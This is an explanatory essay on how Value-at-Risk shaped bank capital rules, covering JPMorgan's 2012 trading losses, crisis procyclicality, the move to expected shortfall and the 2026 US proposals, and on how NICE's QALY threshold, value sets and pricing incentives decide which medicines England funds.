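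On 16 January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The breach lasted four days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million, to allow time for a new VaR model, instead of telling the traders to cut their positions. The bank's reviewers approved the model on 30 January, and it cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million.

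The model's designer, Patrick Hagan, worked with the traders and had never built a VaR model before. He had to enter data into spreadsheets by hand each day, and errors in the calculations lowered the reported VaR. The reviewers had noticed some of the problems, but the bank began using the model before anyone fixed them. The bank also did not lower the VaR limit to match the new model, so the traders could take much more risk without breaching it. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

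JPMorgan told the subcommittee that it had been developing the new model for more than a year and that the old one overstated risk. There was some evidence for the second claim. According to Hagan, the bank's losses had not exceeded the old VaR on a single day in the previous year, though a 95% VaR should be exceeded on about twelve trading days a year. But the bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, and doing so here would have tested whether the new figure, which was half the old one, was right. In May, after the losses had become public, the bank went back to the old model.

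JPMorgan used this 95% VaR for its internal limits and its reports to investors. Its capital requirement depended on a separate 99% VaR, so the new model did not itself reduce the capital the bank had to hold, but the same staff were also working to reduce that requirement. One component of it was the comprehensive risk measure, an estimate of how much certain credit positions could lose in a very bad year. In late February this measure stood at $6.3 billion, three times its level in early January, and the office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage".

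Hagan then proposed splitting the positions between two books, each with its own capital formula, in whatever way gave the lowest total capital requirement. He called the capital calculation "an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula" and thought it exaggerated the risks. Colleagues warned him not to put such things in emails. The bank still let him choose the initial split, on the condition that positions then stayed in the books he had assigned them to.

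The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The loss came close to the $6.3 billion warning partly by luck, because the measure estimated a worst case rather than forecasting the loss. Still, the staff who dismissed the warning had said a loss of that size was hard to imagine.

VaR was only one of five kinds of limit the office used. Two others measured sensitivity to changes in credit prices, one covered losses in a stressed market, and one flagged excessive losses over a set period. The portfolio breached all five. Between January and April, the office went over its limits and loss advisories more than 330 times. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limit, and staff argued that the measures were wrong. Ina Drew, the head of the office, did not order the traders to stop trading until 23 March, after more than two months of breaches.

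The traders also concealed losses. Early in the year they valued their positions near the middle of the range of market prices, but as losses grew they chose more favourable prices within the range. On 23 March the head trader estimated that the portfolio had lost about $300 million even at the most favourable prices, but the traders reported a loss for the day of only $12 million. False valuations like these can hide backtesting exceptions even when the VaR is accurate.

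JPMorgan gave its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), incomplete and sometimes incorrect information about the portfolio. But it did send the OCC routine reports of the breaches and notice that a new model would sharply reduce the Chief Investment Office's VaR. The Senate subcommittee found no evidence that the OCC asked about the breaches or the new model at the time. In November 2012, nine months after the bank adopted the model, the OCC concluded that JPMorgan's management of its VaR models was "an unsafe and unsound banking practice".

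## Did the Value-at-Risk rule worsen crises, and what replaced it?

Even if every bank had reported its risk honestly, the VaR rule could have done harm by making banks sell at the same time. Daníelsson and colleagues gave this warning in 2001, writing that VaR could "induce crashes when they would not otherwise occur". The Basel Committee was then consulting on a second accord that would give banks' own models a larger role.

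### Risk that banks create themselves

A VaR model measures market risk as if, like the weather, it were unaffected by forecasts. But traders who expect volatility sell, and their selling moves prices. Economists call risk that arises from market participants' own behaviour endogenous. It matters little in calm markets, where traders have different positions and attitudes to risk, so their trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, many of them want to sell at once.

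Suppose a bank has $300 million of capital and $1 billion of trading assets. Its VaR is 10% of those assets, or $100 million, so with a multiplier of 3 it needs exactly the $300 million it has. Then prices fall by 5%.

1. The bank loses $50 million. Its remaining capital of $250 million supports a VaR of only $83 million.
2. Recent prices now look more volatile, so the model's VaR rises to 12% of the assets.
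3. At 12%, the bank can hold only $694 million of its remaining $950 million of assets, so it sells 27% of them.
4. Other banks do the same, prices fall further, and the cycle starts again.

Each bank acts sensibly for itself, but none takes into account the losses that its sales impose on the others. Daníelsson and colleagues doubted that publishing more information would help, because banks that see the same figures may behave even more alike.

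The example leaves out the capital formula's 60-day average, which delays the effect of both a jump in VaR and a sale of assets. In the first days of a crash, the pressure to sell would therefore come mostly from lost capital and from the VaR limits banks set for their own traders.

Daníelsson and colleagues examine the rule's own effect by citing simulations of a market whose traders differ in how much they dislike risk. Without regulation, bolder traders buy when prices fall and cautious traders sell. A VaR limit restricts how much risk the bolder traders can take, so fewer buyers remain. In the simulations with a limit, the asset had a lower price and was harder to sell, and shocks had larger and longer effects. The market could also break down in conditions where an unregulated one would have kept working.

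Unlike historical data, a simulation can compare the same market with and without the rule. But this result depends on the limit constraining traders who would otherwise have bought. The paper's example is hedge funds, but the Basel rules applied only to the banks that lent them money, not to the funds themselves.

### The record in 1987, 1998 and 2007–2009

In the 1987 stock market crash, many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to limit losses by selling share futures as prices fall. They all tried to sell at once, the futures markets stopped working properly, and the crash got worse. No regulator had required this strategy, and the VaR rule was still about a decade away. The episode supports the idea of a selling spiral but shows that one can happen without a mandated method.

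By 1998, banks, hedge funds and companies had borrowed heavily in yen to buy dollar assets, which paid higher interest. The dollar weakened after Russia defaulted in August. In October it fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, as traders' automatic sell orders reinforced one another. Daníelsson and colleagues use this case to show that similar trading strategies can deepen a crisis. The case is weak evidence about the VaR rule, because the rule had been in force in the United States for less than a year, many of the sellers were not banks, and two days was too short for the 60-day average to move much.

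The 2007–2009 crisis is a better test, because the rule was well established and the turmoil lasted long enough for the average to reflect it. Backtesting could add to the pressure, because the banks that Begley and colleagues studied averaged about six exceptions a year in this period, which would normally raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.5.

But banks would have cut their exposure anyway, because their lenders were frightened too. In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014), Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found that large financial firms borrowed less relative to their equity when their VaR was high. Shin had helped write the 2001 warning, yet in the 2014 paper's theoretical model, creditors limit how much a firm can borrow, without any regulator.

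The VaR rule probably added to the selling, but neither the simulations nor Adrian and Shin's data show how much. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar firms with similar assets through the same crisis, some subject to the rule and others not.

This criticism is also in tension with the complaint that banks' models disagreed too much. If banks use different models, they may reach their limits at different times. A regulator that makes every bank calculate risk the same way gets figures that are easier to compare, but more banks may sell at the same time.

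### What the Basel Committee conceded

The case that the rule required too little capital before the crisis is much stronger. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) acknowledged that capital against trading had been insufficient to absorb the losses, and that the ten-day VaR had encouraged banks to take on the risk of rare, large losses. Because VaR relied on fairly recent prices, it had also proved procyclical, with required capital low in good times and rising in bad ones. The assumption that banks could sell or hedge their positions within ten days had proved false.

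The Basel Committee also acknowledged that the model-based and standard charges for the same portfolio could differ so much that supervisors might be unable to credibly withdraw approval from a poor model. Yet the threat of withdrawal was the main deterrent to deliberate under-reporting. The Committee did not go as far as the 2001 critics; it called Value-at-Risk procyclical but did not blame it for a crash.

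### The 2009 additions

In July 2009 the Committee added new charges on top of VaR. For one of these, stressed VaR, a bank calculates the VaR of its current portfolio using prices from a year of severe stress, such as 2008. The bank multiplies the result by at least 3 and adds it to the ordinary charge.

A bank with an ordinary VaR of $100 million and a stressed VaR of $250 million needed $1,050 million of capital, instead of $300 million under the old formula. If its ordinary VaR then doubled, the requirement would rise by 29% to $1,350 million, whereas under the old formula it would have doubled. Adding stressed VaR therefore made the requirement higher and steadier, but the sum of the two VaRs did not measure any particular loss.

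Another new charge covered the risk that the issuers of traded bonds would default or be downgraded within a year. Banks calculated it at a 99.9% level, meaning a loss expected once in a thousand years, so they could not check it by backtesting. The comprehensive risk measure that JPMorgan's staff dismissed in 2012 came from the same package.

### Expected shortfall

The Committee regarded these additions as a stopgap, and in May 2012 it proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall. It later settled on a 97.5% level, so the measure is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases.

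In 200 days of trading, the worst 2.5% are five days, with losses of, say, $30 million, $24 million, $20 million, $14 million and $12 million. Their average, $20 million, is the expected shortfall. The 99% VaR, which is the third-largest loss, is also $20 million. If the worst loss had been $80 million instead of $30 million, the VaR would have stayed at $20 million, but the expected shortfall would have risen to $30 million.

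Under a normal distribution, the 97.5% expected shortfall is almost the same as the 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33), so switching measures matters mainly for portfolios with unusually large extreme losses. The switch also corrects the ranking of Avellaneda's bond portfolios. The expected shortfall is about $197 for the diversified portfolio and $3,880 for the concentrated one, which looked safer under VaR.

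Under the new standard, banks calculate expected shortfall for a period of market stress, so they no longer need two separate VaR figures. They must also assume that exiting hard-to-sell assets takes longer than ten days.

Expected shortfall is harder to backtest than VaR. For VaR, a supervisor only has to count exceptions, whatever their size. Expected shortfall averages the losses on the worst days, about six a year at the 97.5% level, so one extreme loss can dominate it. In the example, a single day raised it from $20 million to $30 million. If the bank had forecast $20 million, a supervisor could not tell from that year alone whether the model was bad or the bank had been unlucky.

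Forecasts of expected shortfall are also mathematically harder to rank. No formula that scores expected shortfall alone reliably gives the correct forecast the lowest score over time, although statisticians have found formulas that score it jointly with VaR. Squared error has this property for forecasts of an average, and a different formula has it for VaR.

The Committee therefore kept VaR for backtesting and used expected shortfall to set capital. This is a reasonable compromise, but the backtest still doesn't measure the size of extreme losses, the same flaw in VaR that led the Committee to switch to expected shortfall.

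### Approval desk by desk, and a floor

The Basel Committee also made model approval a separate decision for each trading desk. Each desk has to pass a backtest and a profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks how well the risk model captures what drives the desk's results. A desk that fails must use the standard formula. Every bank has to calculate the standard formula for all its desks anyway, so a supervisor can reject one desk's model without disrupting the whole bank. The Committee no longer trusted models for securitisations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors, so it required the standard formula for all of them.

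The backtest for desks is lenient. Under the final standard, a desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A desk can therefore pass at the 99% level with more than four times as many exceptions as an accurate model would produce on average.

In December 2017 the Committee added an output floor, which requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. The floor limits the reward for gaming the models, because the bank gains nothing by lowering their figures further. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank can still use a very low figure for trading if its figures for loans are high enough.

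### From an agreed standard to national rules

The Committee published its new market-risk standard in January 2016, with a start date of 2019. In January 2019 it revised the standard, reducing the estimated average increase in market-risk capital from about 40% to 22%. It also postponed the start date, first to 2022 and then to 2023. Canada and Japan put the standard into force in early 2024.

Other governments waited to see what the United States would do. The European Union applied most of the remaining Basel reforms in January 2025 but postponed the market-risk part to 2026 and then to January 2027, so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage to American ones. In late 2025 the European Commission consulted on easing the market-risk rules for their first years. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority delayed its version of the reforms to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American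 plans and the competitiveness of British banks. It then proposed giving banks until January 2028 to adopt the new model-based rules.

American regulators first proposed the reforms in July 2023. That version went beyond the Basel standard and would have raised capital requirements substantially. It failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The regulators withdrew it and made a new proposal in March 2026.

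According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the new proposal would replace VaR with expected shortfall and introduce a standard formula as a "credible fallback". It would also raise the trading threshold at which the market-risk rule applies from $1 billion, set in 1996, to $5 billion, although consumer prices have only about doubled since then.

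The US agencies' proposal rejects the Basel output floor for market risk, and Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) notes that other countries might respond by relaxing their own rules. In some circumstances the standard formula would act as a ceiling on the capital a model can require, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). The proposal would also drop one of the statistical tests that trading desks must pass. Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against it, argued that keeping the existing standardised approach as a floor would ensure compliance with US law, the law firm Chapman and Cutler reports.

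The replacement of VaR with expected shortfall has moved through the regulatory process alongside wider changes to bank capital requirements. The regulators' estimates, which Debevoise reproduces, are that market-risk-weighted assets at the nine largest banking groups would rise by about a fifth, from $453 billion to $546 billion, and that the proposal as a whole would raise those groups' required capital by 1.4%. Together with a smaller surcharge for the most important banks and planned changes to stress tests, however, required capital would fall by 4.8%. The regulators argue that the stress tests and the capital rules overlapped, so banks were holding capital twice against some of the same risks. That may be right, but whether expected shortfall is better than VaR is a separate question.

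American regulators had not issued a final rule by 6 December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote by the end of the year, according to *Bowman* (Schroeder, 2026), and *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gave the date as 10 December. The March proposal had no start date, which made it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). Banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028, sixteen years after the Basel Committee first proposed to replace VaR (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*).

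## How does a QALY threshold decide which medicines are bought?

NICE has to compare medicines that do very different things. One may give people with cancer a few more months of life, and another may relieve people's migraines without affecting how long they live. Both come out of the same budget, so NICE converts their benefits into QALYs, which are years of life weighted by their quality.

NICE then compares the new treatment with current care by calculating the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER:

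ICER = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs.

Suppose a drug adds two years of life at a weight of 0.6 and costs £30,000 more than current care. It yields 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 QALYs, so its ICER is £25,000 per QALY. If the weight is 0.4, the same two years yield only 0.8 QALYs and the ICER rises to £37,500.

For most of NICE's history, its threshold was a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The first ICER is in the middle of that range and the second is well above it, although the drug, its price and the patients' survival are the same. With the lower weight, the company would have to reduce the extra cost to £20,000 to bring the ICER back to £25,000 per QALY. The source of the weights can therefore determine whether a drug meets the threshold.

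### How the public values a state of health

For adults, NICE prefers a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. As NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains, patients rate their problems in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels of severity in each area, giving 243 possible health states. The EQ-5D-5L, introduced in 2009, has five levels, giving 3,125 states.

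Patients describe their own health, but the general public determines the weights. Researchers interview a sample of the public about some of the health states, then fit a statistical model that gives every state a weight. The full set of weights is called a value set.

The interviews use a method called time trade-off. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) describes the version that later UK surveys adopted. The interviewer asks the respondent to compare two imaginary lives. One lasts ten years with certain health problems. The other is free of health problems but may be shorter. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at six years, the weight for life with those health problems is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

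Some states seem so bad that respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in them. For these, the interviewer adds ten years of full health to the start of Life B, and again looks for the length of Life A that the respondent finds equally good. The weight is then

(years in Life A − 10) ÷ 10.

Someone who considers seven healthy years as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in a bad state gives that state a weight of −0.3. The lowest possible weight is −1. Death counts as 0, so a drug that only prolongs life in a state with a negative weight reduces the patient's total QALYs.

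In a trial of the method with 121 people in Rotterdam, Janssen and colleagues found that 98% thought the instructions were clear, but 60% had difficulty deciding exactly when the two lives were equal. People also disagreed about severe states. The worst state in the trial had an average weight of −0.10, but many answers were 0 or −1. The method assumes that people would give up the same share of any period, so someone who would trade four years out of ten years would also trade four months out of ten months.

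Respondents think about their own lives, while NICE decides how to divide a budget among other people. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, published by the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, reports that the two perspectives can give different answers. When researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents put better quality of life ahead of longer life.

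### Why a new value set can change the verdict

Until 2026 NICE used weights from interviews done in 1993. Scoring starts at 1 and subtracts about 0.08 for any departure from full health. It subtracts a further 0.12 for moderate pain or 0.38 for extreme pain, with similar deductions in the other four areas of health. If any area is at its worst level, it subtracts another 0.27.

Someone whose only problem is moderate pain therefore scores 0.80, or 0.27 if the pain is extreme. A drug that reduced the pain from extreme to moderate would add 0.53 QALYs a year, about half of it from avoiding the last deduction. A person with extreme pain and extreme anxiety who also cannot carry out usual activities scores −0.07, even if they can walk and wash without difficulty.

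More than a third of the health states in this value set were rated worse than death. In *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), Nancy Devlin and colleagues proposed a replacement for England in which only 5.1% were. NICE declined to use it after independent reviewers criticised the data. According to Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (2023), too many answers were at values easy to reach in the interview, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and some respondents rated a worse state above a better one. Devlin and colleagues disputed some of the criticisms. In the meantime, companies that used the newer questionnaire had to convert the answers to the 1993 weights.

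A second attempt succeeded. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 states, with independent checks on the data throughout. Anxiety, depression and difficulty with usual activities count for more in the new value set than in the 1993 weights. NICE announced on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, as Lamb reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body. In its April consultation, NICE had proposed to use the new weights only in evaluations that started after the change, and not to reopen old decisions solely because the weights had changed.

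*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) tested the effect of the new weights by recalculating 39 past NICE decisions with the same models, changing only the weights.

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +14% | −12% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +10% | −9% |
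| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | −37% | +59% |

The new value set gives most health states a higher weight and raises the lowest weights most, so the weights are closer together. Suppose it raises the weights of three states from 0.5 to 0.65, from 0.6 to 0.7, and from 0.7 to 0.78. A drug that adds two years of life in the middle state would gain 1.4 QALYs instead of 1.2. A drug that moves patients from the worst of these states to the best for five years, without extending their lives, would gain 0.65 QALYs instead of 1.

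The last row of the table includes treatments for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. A rise of 59% would take an ICER of £20,000 to about £31,800. NICE points out that the estimate comes from only eleven ICERs and that most of these drugs provided very few extra QALYs, so a small price cut could reduce their ICERs considerably. After looking at confidential prices, it did not expect much effect on its recommendations. Outsiders cannot check those prices, but the arithmetic makes the direction of the change clear. Lamb is less confident than NICE and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. An ABPI analysis of 71 appraisals also found that the effects varied between types of treatment.

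None of this proves that the old verdicts were wrong or the new ones right. If public preferences have changed, the weights should change too. But some of the difference comes from the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model, and it is hard to say how much.

### From the company's model to the committee's decision

In a standard appraisal, the company submits its evidence and an economic model. The model simulates patients on the new drug and on current care, and adds up each group's costs and QALYs. An independent academic group then reviews the model, questions its assumptions and often calculates its own ICER. A committee that includes clinicians, economists and lay members considers both analyses, hears from patients and doctors, and decides which assumptions are most plausible. If it recommends the drug, the health service has to fund it.

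The company builds the model and gains from a low ICER, much as a bank gained from a low VaR. But the academic group examines each company's model before the committee uses it, whereas supervisors approved a bank's model and then let the bank produce a new figure with it every day. The academic group's review seems to influence decisions. The ABPI's own report, *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), indicates that the ICER behind the decision was closer to the academic group's than to the company's in 70% of topics in 2024–25, up from 55% a year earlier.

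However, NICE's method has no real equivalent of the banks' daily backtesting. Nearly all the models that Biz and colleagues examined covered at least ten years, and one covered 80. Nobody could count the QALYs that patients actually gained until long after the decision, and even then nobody could observe how the same patients would have fared on the old treatment.

The committee also has more discretion over how to use the number than the bank rule allowed. Under that rule, the VaR and the multiplier fixed the capital requirement, and nobody had to decide whether it was reasonable. *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds* explains that a committee can choose the highest ICER it will accept within the range. It may set a lower limit when the evidence is weak and a higher one when a drug has benefits that the QALYs miss. It can therefore accept one drug with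 an ICER of £27,000 and reject another with the same ICER.

In practice, committees have often been strict. In most of the topics that ABPI analysed, the committee applied a limit at the lower end of the range or below £20,000. Committees also reject drugs on cost. *NICE's new methods* gives the example of Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug that NICE turned down in 2016 because it judged the likely benefits did not justify the price.

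NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates. The threshold may still have affected the price of an approved drug, because a company can offer a discount to get below it.

This discretion makes the QALY a less strict mandate than Value-at-Risk. The drawback is that two committees may treat similar drugs differently, and consistency was one of the main reasons for having a common method. But a committee that doubts an ICER can say so and act on its doubts without waiting for the rule to change.

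### What the threshold is supposed to represent

Economists use "threshold" for two quantities. One is the most that society would pay for an extra QALY, which researchers can try to estimate by asking people what they would pay for better health. The other is the opportunity cost, which is what the health service currently spends to produce a QALY. This determines how much health other patients lose when the money goes to a new drug.

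The amount people would pay for a QALY need not equal what it costs the health service to produce one. Suppose people would pay £50,000 for a QALY and the service can produce one for £13,000 by expanding existing care. That is a good argument for a bigger health budget, but it doesn't justify paying £50,000 per QALY for a new drug out of the existing budget, because the same money could produce almost four QALYs elsewhere.

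OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* argues that elected ministers may want the threshold to reflect public aims besides health, such as attracting research and supporting economic growth. Ministers are entitled to pursue those aims, but a committee can no longer use a threshold chosen for those reasons to judge whether a drug improves the population's health overall.

The best-known estimate of the opportunity cost comes from Claxton and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. They compared local health bodies in England that spent different amounts on the same diseases. They first estimated how a small change in a body's total budget affected its spending in each of 23 categories of care, and then how spending in a category affected deaths from the diseases it covered. They converted the results into QALYs. Their central estimate,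 from spending in 2008 and deaths in 2008–2010, was £12,936 per QALY.

At that rate, spending the £30,000 in the first example on the drug would lose other patients about 2.3 QALYs. The drug gains 1.2, so buying it would leave the population about 1.1 QALYs worse off, even though its ICER of £25,000 is within NICE's traditional range. The population would break even if the drug's extra cost were about £15,500.

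Critics argue that the figure is much less certain than it looks. Barnsley, Karlsberg-Schaffer and Sussex, in *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, call the study an excellent attempt at a difficult question but reject its recommendation to lower the threshold. Their main objection, as OHE (2015) summarises it, is that the researchers had so little data that they had to make many strong assumptions. Death records don't measure pain or disability, for instance, so the researchers could not convert deaths to QALYs using those records alone. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because areas with sicker people tend to get more money.

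OHE receives funding from the ABPI, whose members would lose from a lower threshold. But both sides of the dispute have ties to industry. According to the interests listed by Claxton and colleagues, one of the study's own authors worked for OHE, and several others had done paid work for drug companies.

Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative, Not Informative*, point out that later studies also put the cost of a QALY well below £20,000. They see this as remarkable agreement between different methods and data, but the three later studies they cite all share authors with the 2015 one, which weakens the support. Still, the critics would have to find fairly large errors, all in the same direction, to bring the 2008 estimate up to £30,000.

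The £12,936 does not account for the large rise in prices since 2008. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object to updating any estimate of opportunity cost in line with inflation. Doing so assumes that a new drug would displace the same kinds of care as before, from patients with the same needs. If waiting lists have grown, for example, an extra pound might now do more good than it used to.

According to Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, the original range of £20,000 to £30,000 came from deliberation in NICE's early years rather than from either kind of estimate, because nobody then had good evidence of what the health service gave up to pay for new treatments. NICE's manual still later defined the highest acceptable ICER as the opportunity cost of the care that a new treatment displaces. The range stayed the same until April 2026, when the government raised it to £25,000 to £35,000, which moved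 it further from the available estimates of that cost.

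## How did companies, patients and governments respond to the QALY?

A company that sells a new medicine in England knows the highest ICER that NICE normally accepts. Once it has estimated how many QALYs the drug adds, it can work out the most it can charge. Suppose the drug adds 0.5 QALYs per patient and the limit is £30,000 per QALY. The company can then charge £15,000 more than current care costs, however much the drug costs to make, and it has no reason to reveal whether it would accept less.

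### Pricing to the threshold

In *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals*, Woods, Fox and colleagues (2021) calculated how this pricing affects the health of the whole population. In their example, 1,000 patients a year take the drug, the patent lasts ten years, and making the drug costs almost nothing. The health service could produce a QALY for £15,000 by spending the money elsewhere, the figure the Department of Health and Social Care uses. When the patent expires, competitors sell copies and the price falls to the cost of production.

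| Threshold per QALY | Extra price per patient | QALYs lost by other patients | Net effect per patient during the patent | Patients' share of the drug's value over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | £7,500 | 0.5 | 0 | 70% |
| £30,000 | £15,000 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 40% |
| £50,000 | £25,000 | 1.7 | −1.2 | about 0% |

At £30,000, the population loses health for ten years and does not make up the loss until year 26. Above £50,000, it never makes up the loss. Woods and colleagues also applied their method to 12 real NICE appraisals. As a share of the health the drug could have added, the results ranged from a 94% gain to a 160% loss.

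Actual ICERs suggest that many companies price this way. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) collected the ICERs of drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. The median rose from about £21,500 in the first five years to about £28,600 in the last six, and for cancer drugs it was exactly £30,000. But drugs against infections had a median of only £6,478, so something other than the threshold, perhaps competition, must keep some prices down.

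Companies usually get under the threshold by offering a confidential discount. *Promoting population health through pharmaceutical policy* (Angelis, Lomas and colleagues, 2023) points out that a company has an incentive to choose a discount that puts its drug's ICER just below the threshold. The list price stays high, which helps the company negotiate with other countries. The health service pays less, but NICE has to black out figures in its published documents, so outsiders can no longer repeat the calculation and one of the main advantages of a mandated method is lost.

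Other companies withdraw from appraisals before NICE reaches a decision. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) reports that the share of appraisals ended this way has grown, and that cost-effectiveness probably contributed. Among ten companies that the journal examined in *Is the government's pricing dispute with industry affecting medicines access for patients?*, almost 80% of the terminated appraisals were for new uses of existing medicines. One possible reason is that a discount for the new use could also reduce what the company earns from the old one.

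A company that cuts its price to bring an ICER down from £45,000 to £30,000 saves the health service money, so pricing to the threshold isn't gaming in the usual sense. Some economists even consider the result desirable. *A theory on ICER pricing and optimal levels of cost-effectiveness thresholds* cites work by Danzon and colleagues arguing that companies should receive all of a drug's value while the patent lasts, to reward research, because the public gets most of the value afterwards. But this argument assumes that the patent is the right length and that the threshold equals the health service's opportunity cost. Angelis and colleagues put the best share for manufacturers at about a quarter of a drug's long-term value. In the example above, manufacturers receive 30% at a threshold of £15,000 and 60% at £30,000. So a government that sets a threshold is largely setting prices, and if the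 threshold is too high, patients lose even when companies follow the rules.

### Studies that companies pay for

A company can also lower its ICER by choosing favourable assumptions, which is much closer to gaming. In *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies*, Bell, Urbach and colleagues (2006) reviewed 494 studies published up to 2001, which reported 1,433 cost-per-QALY ratios. The median was $13,083 per QALY in industry-funded studies and $27,400 in the others. After adjusting for factors including disease, country and study quality, they found that the odds of a ratio below $50,000 per QALY were 3.2 times as high in industry-funded studies.

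Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, repeated the exercise with 8,192 studies published between 1976 and 2021, 2,437 of them sponsored by industry. About 78% of the sponsored studies reported an ICER below $50,000, compared with 65% of the others. After adjustment, sponsored studies had 2.06 times the odds of reporting an ICER below $50,000 and 3.34 times the odds of reporting one below $150,000. Among the 5,877 studies in which the treatment improved health at extra cost, the sponsored ones reported ICERs 33% lower. A 33% reduction would turn an ICER of £39,000, which NICE would normally reject, into about £26,000.

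Neither study proves that sponsors distorted anything. Companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they already expect to be good value, and they may not publish disappointing results. Xie and Zhou also could not check whether each study compared the drug with a suitable alternative. They did find that sponsored studies had lower ICERs when based on an economic model, which requires many assumptions about the long term, but not significantly lower ones when based on costs and outcomes recorded in a clinical trial. This suggests that the choice of assumptions may explain some of the difference.

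In *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, Miners, Garau and Fidan (2005) avoided the problem of comparing different drugs. In 27 of NICE's first 62 appraisals, they could compare the company's ICER with one that university researchers had calculated for the same technology. The company's figure was lower in 21 appraisals, the same in two and higher in four. This is stronger evidence of bias than the larger studies, although it is old. It also supports the way NICE works, because the committee sees both figures. Xie and Zhou are more worried about poorer countries, which often rely on published studies because they can't afford their own analysis.

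### Exceptions to the threshold

Patients who could not get a drug objected to the threshold itself. In the late 2000s NICE rejected several cancer drugs that prolonged life, and the criticism was so fierce that NICE created an exception. From 2009, a drug could qualify if it added at least three months of life for patients with less than 24 months to live. NICE then gave the health gains up to about 1.7 times their usual weight, which raised the limit to £50,000 per QALY. In doing so, NICE accepted that the same amount of health could count for more when the patient was close to death. According to an estimate cited in *NICE’s new methods*, the drugs NICE recommended under this exception between 2009 and 2011 gave cancer patients 12,401 QALYs a year, while other patients lost between 18,330 and 27,496.

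The government went further in 2010 and set up the Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected as too expensive or had not yet assessed. It thereby conceded that one disease could escape the threshold altogether. The fund's annual spending rose from £200 million in 2011/12 to over £400 million in 2014/15, according to *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?*

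The fund's results were poor. *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs* cites an analysis by Aggarwal and colleagues of the 47 drug uses the fund covered in January 2015. Most had been approved based on studies that showed little or no improvement in survival. The case for the fund also rested on an assumption that the public values health gains for cancer patients up to twice as highly as gains for others. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, a review of the research, found that people consistently see cancer as special but do not consistently favour cancer patients when they have to choose between patients. In 2016 the government put the fund's decisions back under NICE. The fund now pays for promising cancer drugs while researchers collect more evidence.

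In 2022 NICE replaced the end-of-life exception with a weighting for severity. NICE compares the QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those that the general population of the same age and sex can expect. It multiplies the QALYs gained from a treatment by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of the expected total, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%. For example, patients who can expect one more QALY instead of ten lose nine. Nine is too few to qualify for extra weight, but it is 90% of the expected total, so NICE multiplies their gains by 1.2. At the top of the old range, the weights raised the limit from £30,000 to £36,000 or £51,000.

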